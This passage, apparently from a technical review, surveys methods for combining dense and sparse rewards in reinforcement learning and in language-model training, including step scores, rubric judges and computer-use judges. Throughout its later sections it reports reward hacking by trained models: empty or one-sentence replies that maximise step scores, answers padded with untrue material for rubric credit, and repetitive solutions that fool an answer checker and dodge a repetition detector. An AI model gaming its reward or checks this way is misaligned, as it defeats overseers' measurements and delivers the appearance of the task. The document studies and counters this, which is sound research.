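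Suppose the bonus in the corridor is 0.5, and the agent loops between cells 3 and 4 but has stepped into the goal at least once. In cell 4, stepping into the goal has a Q of 1 and an A of 0.5, while turning back has a Q of 0 and an A of 2.37. The agent therefore keeps turning back until ξ falls below about 0.54, a little under halfway through the fade. If it has never reached the goal, Q is 0 for both actions, and after the fade it has no reason to prefer either. Fading therefore works only if the dense signal has already led the agent to some successes.

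PIES replaced a 2015 method that turned any bonus into a potential, which the agent learned during training. That potential depended on both the state and the action, so it shifted the values of different actions by different amounts. The agent had to add the current potential back before comparing actions, but the original method added back only the starting potential, which was zero. Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a 2-by-2 grid with a bonus for moving away from the goal, and the agent never settled on the best policy. Adding back the current potential fixed this, but the agent then learned more slowly with a good bonus than with none. PIES found the best policy despite the bad bonus and learned slightly faster with the good one.

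It is difficult to choose how fast to fade the bonus. On the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues used C = 5 for the bad bonus and C = 50 for the good one, so they had to know which bonus was good. Their two larger tasks, a 20-by-20 grid and a pole-balancing task, used only good bonuses. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also criticizes fixed schedules because they waste samples on bad advice and can drop good advice too soon.

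A program can also learn the weights. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, train the agent on

r(s, a) + z(s, a)f(s, a),

where r is the true reward, f is the dense bonus and z is a weight that can differ for every state and action. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the agent improves its policy on the combined reward. In the second, the program works out how a small change in each weight would have changed that policy, and adjusts the weights in the direction that raises the true return. A weight can become negative, which turns a bonus for moving left into a penalty for it. In tests on pole balancing and simulated robots, the method made use of helpful bonuses and ignored harmful ones or even turned them into helpful ones.

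The second step relies on the true reward, so it has the same weakness as fading. If no episode in a batch reaches the goal, every true return is zero and the weights get no signal. In the pole-balancing task, the true reward was −1 for dropping the pole, which an untrained agent does all the time. A task where an untrained agent almost never succeeds would be a much harder test.

### Choosing among dense rewards by their sparse score

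Another option is to train each agent on a dense reward throughout and use the sparse score only to choose between rewards. Singh, Lewis and Barto studied this as a design problem. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem as one in which the designer has a set of possible rewards, a range of environments and a score. When agents have limited abilities, the reward that produces the best score may differ from the score itself. The best reward therefore depends on the agent, which fits Booth and colleagues' finding that a reward tuned for one algorithm may do badly with another.

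Faust and colleagues automated the choice of weights on the terms of the standard reward for four simulated robots. Their program trained up to 1,000 agents per task, 100 at a time, each with different weights. It scored each agent over 50 episodes and used the results to pick the next weights. For comparison, they used the same search tool to tune the learning rate and other settings while leaving the reward unchanged. Searching over rewards worked better on all four robots with SAC, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and on two of the four with PPO. The gains were small on simple robots, but on the humanoid, the most complex one, the gain in distance travelled with SAC was 489%.

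The search takes a lot of computation, because training 1,000 agents for 2 million steps each takes 2 billion steps for a single task. The scores were also distances and heights, which differ between almost any two agents. If every agent scores zero, the search has no basis for choosing. In earlier work on robot navigation, some of the same researchers selected rewards by whether the robot reached its goal. They explain that this worked because many of the practice goals were easy to reach.

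Eureka (2024) uses a language model to write candidate rewards as code. It trains agents on hundreds of candidates in parallel and starts the next round from the best ones. Wang and colleagues tested a much smaller version in their MiniGrid study. They had the model write three rewards, trained an agent on each for 500 episodes, and kept the best one for full training. Success on DoorKey-8×8 rose from 58.3% with a single reward to 92.3%.

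This gain is almost exactly what we would expect from chance. The generated rewards for that puzzle mostly either worked or failed completely. If each has a 58.3% chance of working, the chance that at least one of three works is 1 − 0.417³, or 93%. On KeyCorridor, where a single reward gave 31.2%, the same calculation predicts 67%. The selected rewards reached only 60.1%, perhaps because a short trial may not always identify the best candidate.

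Sparse scores can also shape a reward directly. Bahrpeyma describes a method that ranks recorded episodes using sparse evidence, fits a dense reward to the rankings, and alternates this with training the policy. This resembles preference learning in which a teacher compares whole episodes.

Selection can reject only faults that appear during the search, and Metoyer's reset action appeared afterwards. The winner also needs to be scored again on new seeds.

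### Diagnosing a reward and rewriting it

Discarding a bad reward wastes whatever was right about it. The main proposal of Wang and colleagues is to find out what went wrong and ask the language model to fix it. After training an agent on a reward for 500 episodes, their program checks two rules:

- if the average shaped reward per episode is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%, the agent may be collecting bonuses without finishing;
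- if the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, the bonuses may be too weak.

The program sends the language model the code the model wrote, the training results and any warning, and the model writes a new version. After at most three rounds, a new agent trains on the final reward for 3,000 episodes. The threshold of 0.5 suits MiniGrid, where the reward for reaching the goal is at most 1, and would need rescaling for environments with a different reward scale.

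This raised success on KeyCorridor from 31.2% to 86.7%. To find out why, Wang and colleagues removed parts of the feedback. One version gave the model only the training results. Another added a fixed list of common faults, but no warning about which one had occurred.

| Puzzle | Single attempt | Rewrite from results only | Results and list of faults | Results, list and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
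| DoorKey-8×8 | 58.3% | 68.6% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 31.2% | 11.5% | 70.7% | 86.7% |
| UnlockPickup | 15.8% | 6.8% | not tested | 24.3% |

Most of the improvement on KeyCorridor came from the list of faults, which any designer could put in the first prompt. The warnings added another 16 points, but with ten runs per version this difference could be due to chance.

The 86.7% result is unstable. The same paper reports five smaller repeat experiments with the full method on KeyCorridor, each with three to five runs, and their averages range from 35% to 71%.

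This instability also affects the test in which Wang and colleagues removed one rule at a time. Without the first rule, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, and they concluded that the rule had raised false alarms and led the model to damage good rewards. That is plausible, but removing the third rule, for agents that stop improving, lowered success from 71% to 18%, even though that rule could not take effect in 500 episodes. Since removing a rule that did nothing changed the result by 53 points, a change of 29 points is weak evidence about the first rule.

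In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave three language models a full description of the interface and the list of faults from the start, then compared each model's first reward with its rewritten version on two puzzles. Rewriting changed the results by −5.6 to +15.7 points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The better prompt had already improved the first attempt, which reached 79.2% on DoorKey-8×8 and 52.1% on KeyCorridor with Claude Haiku 4.5, the model in the original study.

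The test was too small to rule out a useful effect. The largest gain came with Claude Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where success rose from 84.2% to 99.9%. Four of the ten pairs of runs improved and the other six tied. With only four differing pairs, the lowest possible p-value in this test is 0.125, even before correction.

Wang and colleagues also compared rewriting with a small search that used the same number of model calls and training episodes. The search scored higher on both puzzles, 98.4% against 94.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% against 46.5% on KeyCorridor, but neither difference was clear. On this evidence, either method is a reasonable choice and is best started from a complete prompt.

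The rules fail on tasks that have no success signal. Wang and colleagues also tried the method on simulated runners, for which the code always recorded a success rate of zero, even though their rewards were in the thousands. The first rule therefore gave a warning every time, and the model kept removing useful terms. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, agents trained on the rewritten rewards had a return of 525, compared with 882 for agents trained on the standard reward for the same total number of episodes. Replacing the success rate with the trend in the return stopped the false warnings but did not improve the results.

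### Stopping before the true return falls

When a dense reward is good enough early in training but harmful later, the experimenter can stop training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why the true return can rise and then fall. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Their explanation builds on the picture from Skalse and colleagues' proof, in which policies are points and rewards are directions. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. An agent that starts with random behaviour is inside the solid, and training on a proxy moves it in the proxy's direction. If this direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, the true return rises too. Eventually the agent reaches a face and slides along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy,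 which may lower the true return.

For example, suppose that in two dimensions the true reward points along (1, 0) and the proxy points 60 degrees away, along (0.5, 0.87). At first, each unit of movement raises the proxy return by 1 and the true return by 0.5. Then the agent reaches a face that runs along (−0.6, 0.8). Each unit of movement along this face still raises the proxy return, but only by 0.39, and it lowers the true return by 0.6.

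Karwowski and colleagues turn this slowdown into a stopping rule. The experimenter needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction).

In the example, θ is 60 degrees and the proxy has length 1, so the threshold is 0.87. The agent continues through the first stretch, where the gain is 1, and stops at the face, where it is 0.39. The rule works because any movement that gains at least sin θ is within 90 − θ degrees of the proxy's direction, and therefore within 90 degrees of every direction the true reward could have, so the true return can't fall.

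The rule has to guard against every possible true reward, so it can stop too early. A true reward along (−0.5, 0.87) is also 60 degrees from the proxy. If that were the actual reward, moving further along the same face would raise the true return by 0.99 per unit.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the true return peaks and then falls as a proxy is optimised more strongly. They generated small grid worlds, random environments and decision trees, and found a fall in 19.3% of their experiments. The fall was less severe when the agent discounted the future more heavily. Each proxy was a mixture of the true reward and an unrelated random reward, so we can't infer from this figure how often a hand-written dense reward would cause a fall.

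The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but it also reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. It also requires estimates of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, which are noisy and take a lot of resources to compute in large environments. If the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds.

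With a simulated teacher, it usually takes less work to keep the checkpoint with the highest success rate, using separate episodes to choose it and to score it. This selects the policy using the true objective, so it would not work in a real application where nobody can compute that objective.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Instead of stopping training early, a designer can limit how far the agent moves from a policy they already trust. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan develop this idea in *Correlated Proxies*. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the trusted one. The correlation can break down because the new policy visits other states or takes other actions.

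Let r be the correlation and measure each reward in units of its standard deviation under the trusted policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. How much the average of this remainder can shift depends on how differently the new policy spends its time. The result is a lower limit on the true gain:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)D)].

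Each gain is the new policy's average reward per step minus the trusted policy's, with later steps discounted. D is the chi-squared divergence. It is 1 less than the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the square of the new policy's share of time on the pair divided by the trusted policy's share. Training on the part in square brackets rewards the agent for improving on the proxy only while it stays close to the states and actions that the trusted policy visits.

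The corridor with a bonus of 0.4 shows both the benefit and the drawback. If the trusted policy steps right 90% of the time and left 10%, and the time after an episode ends counts as a waiting state with no reward, the shaped and sparse rewards have a correlation of 0.91.

| Policy | Proxy gain | Penalty | Proxy gain minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loop between cells 3 and 4 | 0.102 | 2.035 | −1.933 |
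| Walk straight to the goal | −0.003 | 0.093 | −0.096 |

Without the penalty, looping ranks first of the three policies. With it, looping ranks far below the other two, because the trusted policy rarely turns back at cell 4. But the trusted policy now ranks above walking straight to the goal, although the direct walk has a higher true return (0.81 against 0.76). The penalty stops the agent from exploiting the bonus, but it doesn't give the agent the true objective.

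Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan penalise differences in the states visited as well as the actions taken. A simpler penalty that compares only the actions two policies choose in each state can miss large differences. For example, a policy that copies the direct walk except in cell 4, where it turns back, chooses a different action in only one cell out of five. But it never finishes, and its discounted time in cells 3 and 4 is about five times as long.

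The method needs a trusted policy that is already fairly good. If that policy never reaches the goal, the sparse reward is always zero on the steps it takes, and no proxy can correlate with a constant. An untrained agent won't work as the trusted policy on a hard sparse task, so the designer would need a better one, such as a policy trained on demonstrations. If the new policy takes an action that the trusted policy never takes, D is infinite and the method gives no guarantee.

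Karwowski and colleagues derive a related penalty that needs no trusted policy. It applies to the part of a policy's visit counts that is perpendicular to the proxy reward. The policy that maximises the penalised objective has the best worst-case true return. Like their stopping rule, the penalty depends on an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and true rewards.

### Treating the designed reward as a first guess

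A hand-written reward can also serve as a starting point for the reward model. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, use the sum

r̂(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a)).

Here r⁰ is a fixed prior reward, and r′ is a network that learns a correction to it from comparisons between clips. The fitting works as before, except that the Bradley–Terry formula uses the sum r⁰ + r′. The prior reward guides the agent before any labels arrive.

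The experiments covered three kinds of prior reward: a simple hand-written one, such as minus the distance to an object; one written by GPT-5; and one learned from demonstrations. A scripted teacher labelled the clips using the benchmark's own reward. On two robot-arm tasks, agents trained on a prior reward alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while agents that also learned a correction reached 100%. Keeping the prior fixed mattered on a button-pressing task, where training a network on demonstrations and then retraining it on comparisons stalled at 20% success, while the sum of a fixed prior and a correction reached 100%.

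The prior reward also reduces the harm from wrong labels. With 10% of the teacher's labels wrong, the standard method succeeded 16.0% of the time on the button task, compared with 98.8% for the version with a hand-written prior. With 15% wrong, the figures were 2.3% and 46.0%. When the labels were correct, even a prior with its sign reversed led to 100% success, since the correction network receives the prior's value as input and can learn to undo it.

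In a test where five volunteers made 400 comparisons in total, the version with a prior learned faster than the standard method. However, the screen showed each clip's total reward as a reference, so the volunteers' choices may have followed the benchmark's reward more closely than a person's judgement normally would.

Cao and colleagues reduce the gap between the prior reward and the teacher's labels with a learned correction. If the teacher's dense reward favours looping, the correction will favour it too. The labels also can't directly correct the prior's faults in behaviour that no labelled clip covers. The program rescales the prior to a standard deviation of 1 and limits the correction to between −1 and 1 per step, so an extreme error in the prior could be too large to cancel.

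An older proposal needs no labels. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward that a designer writes as evidence about the true objective. They assume that a designer tests a reward in some training environment and tends to choose one that leads to good behaviour there. In their model, the probability of choosing a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces in training),

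where β describes how good the designer is at this. From the chosen reward, the agent works backwards to a probability for each possible true objective. Two objectives that would lead to the same behaviour in training remain about equally likely, even if the designer wrote down only one of them.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a grid world where a robot crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer's reward does not mention lava because the training map has none, but lava covers 5% of the test map. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through the lava. A robot that treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wants can't tell whether lava is harmless or terrible, since either would have led to the same training behaviour, so it plans for the worst case and avoids the lava.

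The same caution makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that their method has to solve a planning problem many times and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It works less well when the designer's reward depends on a classifier, which can mistake lava for the target. The method deals with new situations and assumes that the designer chose a reward that works in training. That assumption would be wrong for the corridor, where the looping happens in the training environment itself.

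### Matching the remedy to the failure

| Failure | Remedy | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A repeated bonus makes looping better than finishing | Turn the bonus into potential-based shaping, or fade it out | For fading, the agent must reach the goal before the fade ends |
| Some candidate rewards work and others fail completely | Train briefly on several and keep the one with the highest success rate | At least one agent must succeed during the trial, and the final score needs new seeds |
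| Generated reward code contains a recognisable mistake | Describe the interface and common faults in the prompt, then rewrite if the reward is high and success is low | The task must have a success signal |
| The true return rises and then falls | Choose an earlier policy by its success rate, or use the angle rule | The experimenter must know the true score or a limit on the angle |
| The proxy is reliable only for familiar behaviour | Penalise differences from the states and actions of a trusted policy | The trusted policy must sometimes succeed |
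| The reward model has too few labels, or some are wrong | Add a fixed prior reward and learn a correction | The teacher's own reward must be sound |
| The agent meets something that the designer never considered | Treat the designed reward as evidence and plan for the worst case | The set of possible rewards must include one close to the true objective |
| The proxy pays as much for cheating as for success | Detect and penalise the cheating, as in the cleaning world, or reward the outcome directly | The program must be able to observe the difference |

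## Step-by-step rewards and final outcomes in language models

Researchers now train language models with the same pairing of a dense signal and a sparse objective. The dense signal may be a score for each step of reasoning, a checklist for the answer, or an evaluation by another model. The sparse objective may be a correct final answer, a program that passes hidden tests, or a completed task on a computer. Training on the dense signal alone can fail, as it does in the corridor, but the language model often learns to write almost nothing, whereas the agent in the corridor goes in circles.

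### How a step score becomes a training signal

An outcome reward depends only on the end result. The model writes a solution, a program extracts the final answer, and the reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A process reward scores the intermediate steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, a 2026 comparison of the two, checks the model's steps against a reference solution to a school maths problem and sets the reward to the fraction that are correct. Many researchers instead use a process reward model, a network that estimates whether each step is right given the problem and the steps before it.

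A common training algorithm is GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each answer the advantage

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes every word of a wrong answer less likely, including any good steps in it. If all eight are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

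Step scores make it possible to credit steps separately. The standard method gives each step the sum of the scores from that step to the end. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows how this went wrong in an answer with three planning steps and six solving steps. The last column gives the credit under the paper's alternative.

| Step | Score | Sum from here on | Alternative credit |
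|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summing the step scores makes all the planning steps more likely and all the solving steps less likely, even step 4, which scored 0.90. The model learns to plan without solving anything. The alternative gives each step the lowest score still to come, and gives nothing to steps after the worst one. The code approximates this by putting more weight on low scores. Every step of the faulty answer then loses credit, and step 5, the first error, loses the most.

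The sign of the step scores also affects how many steps a model is rewarded for writing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, turns the estimated probability q that a step is correct into the reward log q, which is never positive. Ten steps that are each 95% likely to be correct then total −0.51, while a single harmless remark at 99% totals −0.01, so the model is rewarded for writing less. With positive scores, it can instead raise its total by adding unnecessary steps.

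### Training on step scores alone

DeepSeek tried process rewards early in the R1 project and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists the reasons given in the company's report. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A model that scores the steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it adds another pipeline. DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for accuracy and format instead. For tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, Guo and colleagues relied on human-written data and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

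Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this reward hacking in later experiments, reported in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The only reward came from one of two public process reward models, and they tracked the share of correct final answers separately.

With the first reward model, Skywork, the reward for a solution was the score of its last step. This reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the second, from Qwen, the reward was the lowest score of any step. It reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so the reward model gave it a full score.

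To find out what Skywork was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 before training, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% survived rewording, but the answers were still nearly all wrong, so it isn't evidence of good reasoning. The experiment shows that the score can rise without the model learning to solve the problems. It doesn't show that process rewards do worse than outcome rewards, because the small model could barely solve these problems before training and there was no run trained on correct answers for comparison.

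Cheng and colleagues made that comparison on about 8,000 maths problems. They trained three models on correct answers only, on step scores only, or on both, using their alternative credit rule for the step scores. In the combined version, only 800 of the problems had known answers. The table shows average accuracy (%) on five maths benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Answers only | Step scores only | Both |
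|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training on step scores alone worked about as well as training on correct answers alone, and runs that used step scores needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. Combining the two worked best on all three models, though the size of the gain is less certain. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combination beat answers alone by 5 points, but the advantage drops to 0.6 points without one 40-question test, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%.

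Each figure also comes from the best checkpoint of its run, so it doesn't show what happened later. In every run on step scores alone, the model eventually learned to raise its scores without answering correctly. In the run that Cheng and colleagues plot, accuracy dropped sharply at training step 270 of 500 while the step scores kept rising. The model had begun to write replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. With the standard summed credit, training collapsed earlier, at step 25, and accuracy soon fell to about 30%, below that of the untrained model. Adding the 800 known answers prevented the late collapse.

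The alternative rule delays cheating but doesn't remove the incentive to write little, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. The Qwen reward in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment also used the minimum, and that model's answers collapsed to a single sentence. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports the same two outcomes: empty answers under a reward model trained on step labels, and a single reasoning step under one trained without them.

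Language agents, which act over many turns, can show a slower version of the problem. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the process reward kept rising during training while the success rate peaked and then fell. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) got no useful signal from step-by-step rewards at all, despite trying several ways of splitting answers into steps and scoring them across three model sizes and two datasets.

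One remedy is to use step scores only to compare answers with the same outcome. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) centres the scores within each outcome group, so that fluent wrong answers as a group gain no advantage over correct ones. Unlike the 800-answer approach, this method needs a known answer for every problem.

### Rubrics and judges

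Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no single correct answer to check. Researchers can instead write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have a language model judge which ones an answer meets. Suppose a rubric gives weight 5 to naming the right drug, 3 to stating the dose and −2 to recommending an unnecessary test. An answer that names the drug, omits the dose and avoids the test gets 5 points on a scale from −2 to 8, which rescales to (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

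Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They had three stronger models from different companies serve as reference judges, applying the same rubrics to the same answers. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three reference judges rejected.

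| Training judge | Rejected credits, medicine | Rejected credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The most common error was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

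The rubric remained flawed even with a better judge. For the medical model trained with the strong judge, the reference judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, so adding material usually raised the score, whether or not it was true. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between this weighting and the changes in quality as a correlation, because they did not train on a rebalanced rubric. They ran each configuration only once.

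*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus random noise. Noise averages out over many answers, but the model can learn to exploit a consistent bias. Nobody observes the true reward, so experimenters need a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores answers to unfamiliar questions with both judges every 20 steps, and also tracks the training reward to check that a remedy isn't just slowing learning.

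Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sample ten answers per question, and measure how much less likely those answers become when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric. It tracked the reference judges' scores in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and its best point fell within 100 training steps of theirs. The training judge's score kept rising to the end or close to it, so it was not useful for deciding when to stop training.

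### A judge for computer-use agents

Computer-use agents click and type in ordinary applications, and a program usually checks at the end whether the task is done. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, replaced this rule with a judge model that reads the screenshots and scores both the whole attempt and every step. Their reward for an attempt is

R = S + 2 × (mean step score),

where S is the score for the whole attempt, based on qualities such as how much of the task the agent completed. A step that completes part of the task scores +0.15, an ordinary correct step 0 and a harmful wrong action −0.15. The step term therefore lies between −0.3 and +0.3. In a ten-step attempt with two completed parts, one wrong action and seven ordinary steps, it adds only 0.03. Because the formula uses the mean, a longer attempt earns nothing extra for its length. GRPO then compares eight attempts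 at the same task and gives every step of an attempt the same advantage.

Wan and colleagues trained two agents on browser, presentation and operating-system tasks, with rewards from either the judge or the original rule, and used the rule to score them on unseen tasks. For one agent, average success was 28.0% after training with the judge and 22.9% after training with the rule. For the other, it was 31.6% and 30.2%. Across all six combinations of agent and domain, average success was 3.3 percentage points higher after training with the judge, with a standard error of 1.15. Training with the rule gave higher success on the training tasks, so the judge's advantage was in transfer to new tasks. Each domain had only 12 to 24 training tasks.

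The evidence that the step scores caused this is weaker. On the presentation tasks, one agent reached these success rates:

| Reward | Test success |
|---|---|
| Rule | 30.4% |
| Judge, pass or fail | 35.9% |
| Judge, graded score | 33.6% |
| Judge, graded score plus step scores | 38.8% |

Most of the gain over the rule came from the judge's pass-or-fail verdict. The step scores added 5.2 points to the graded score, but the full reward beat the simple verdict by only 2.9, and repeated runs of the same setup vary by about 2 points. Wan and colleagues also tried crediting each step with its own score, which changed the six results by between −10.0 and +10.3 points, with no consistent gain. SeekJudge is therefore evidence for using a good judge of whole attempts, but only weak evidence for step-by-step rewards.

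The judge also depended on the rule, because Wan and colleagues calibrated its overall score on about 1,000 attempts that the rule had labelled. When the calibration used none of these attempts, success on the presentation tasks was 36.5%, still well above the rule's 30.4%.

They also measured how much more the judge's pass rate rose during training than the rule's. For one agent, the judge's rate rose by 13.7 points and the rule's by 9.5, so the rule did not confirm 4.2 points of the judge's increase. With CUAJudge, an earlier judge model, the judge's rate rose by 30.1 points, of which 25.0 were unconfirmed.

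### Potential-based shaping for agents

Potential-based shaping is more useful for an agent that takes many turns than for a model that writes one answer, because the agent can revisit the same situation. In *PGPO*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply this shaping to household tasks in a text world and to a simulated online shop, where the reward comes only at the end. They sample a group of attempts at a task and set the potential of each observation to the average return of the attempts that passed through it. An action's signal is the potential after it minus the potential before it.

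Suppose an agent succeeded in a quarter of the attempts in which it saw the cabinet closed and in half of those in which it saw it open. Opening the cabinet then earns the difference, 0.25, even in an attempt that later fails. A wasted move that leaves the agent in front of the closed cabinet earns 0. If the attempts containing these two actions both failed, a method that uses only each attempt's own outcome would treat the actions alike. Zheng and colleagues report strong results against comparable methods.

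Their method doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same, as they point out. Over an attempt, the raw differences cancel, leaving the final reward minus the first potential. But the method then divides the differences by their spread, which varies between observations, weights them by the task's difficulty and adds them to another advantage. The potentials also change with every group of attempts, and identical observations can follow different histories, so they may not show whether the agent is already carrying the mug.

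The method also shares a weakness of sparse rewards. It weights the potential signal most heavily on tasks where no attempt succeeds, but if the reward is given only for success, every potential on those tasks is zero, and so is the signal.

The guarantee can hold for language agents under stricter conditions. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) solves the problem of hidden differences by defining the potential on the whole interaction history. The other conditions described earlier still apply, including a zero potential when the agent runs out of turns. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for a fixed language model, proves the guarantee for tasks with a limited number of turns and no discounting. But its experiments set the potential to zero everywhere, so they don't test whether shaping helps. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026) notes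 that the guarantee applies to a fixed potential on the full state, while a language agent sees only part of its environment.

### Where the comparison with grid worlds is weak

A model writing a single answer can't loop as an agent in the corridor can, because every new step lengthens the text and the model never returns to an earlier state. The closest equivalent is padding the answer with steps that score well, which exploits the kind of repeated bonus that Wang and colleagues warn about. Potential-based shaping has no effect if the training algorithm uses only the total reward for each answer. Without discounting, the shaping terms add up to the same constant for every answer to a question, and GRPO subtracts that constant.

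Another difference is that a program can list the policies in a small grid world, but nobody can list the answers a learned judge would score highest. The judge's faults are therefore often discovered through training. Checking the judge against a second model helps only if the second model doesn't share those faults. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the two made nearly the same mix of errors.

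The final check can also be wrong. Wan and colleagues compared the rule-based check with a strong judge model on about 1,000 recorded attempts. The two disagreed on 71, and a person who didn't know which verdict came from which method sided with the judge on 48 of them. Part of the measured gap between the judge and the rule may therefore come from the rule's errors.

A model can also learn to exploit the program that checks its answers. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, where the reward combined answer correctness with doubled step scores, the program began accepting long, highly repetitive solutions as correct at training step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365. Cheng and colleagues then tried giving no reward for answers flagged by a repetition detector, but this helped little because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.
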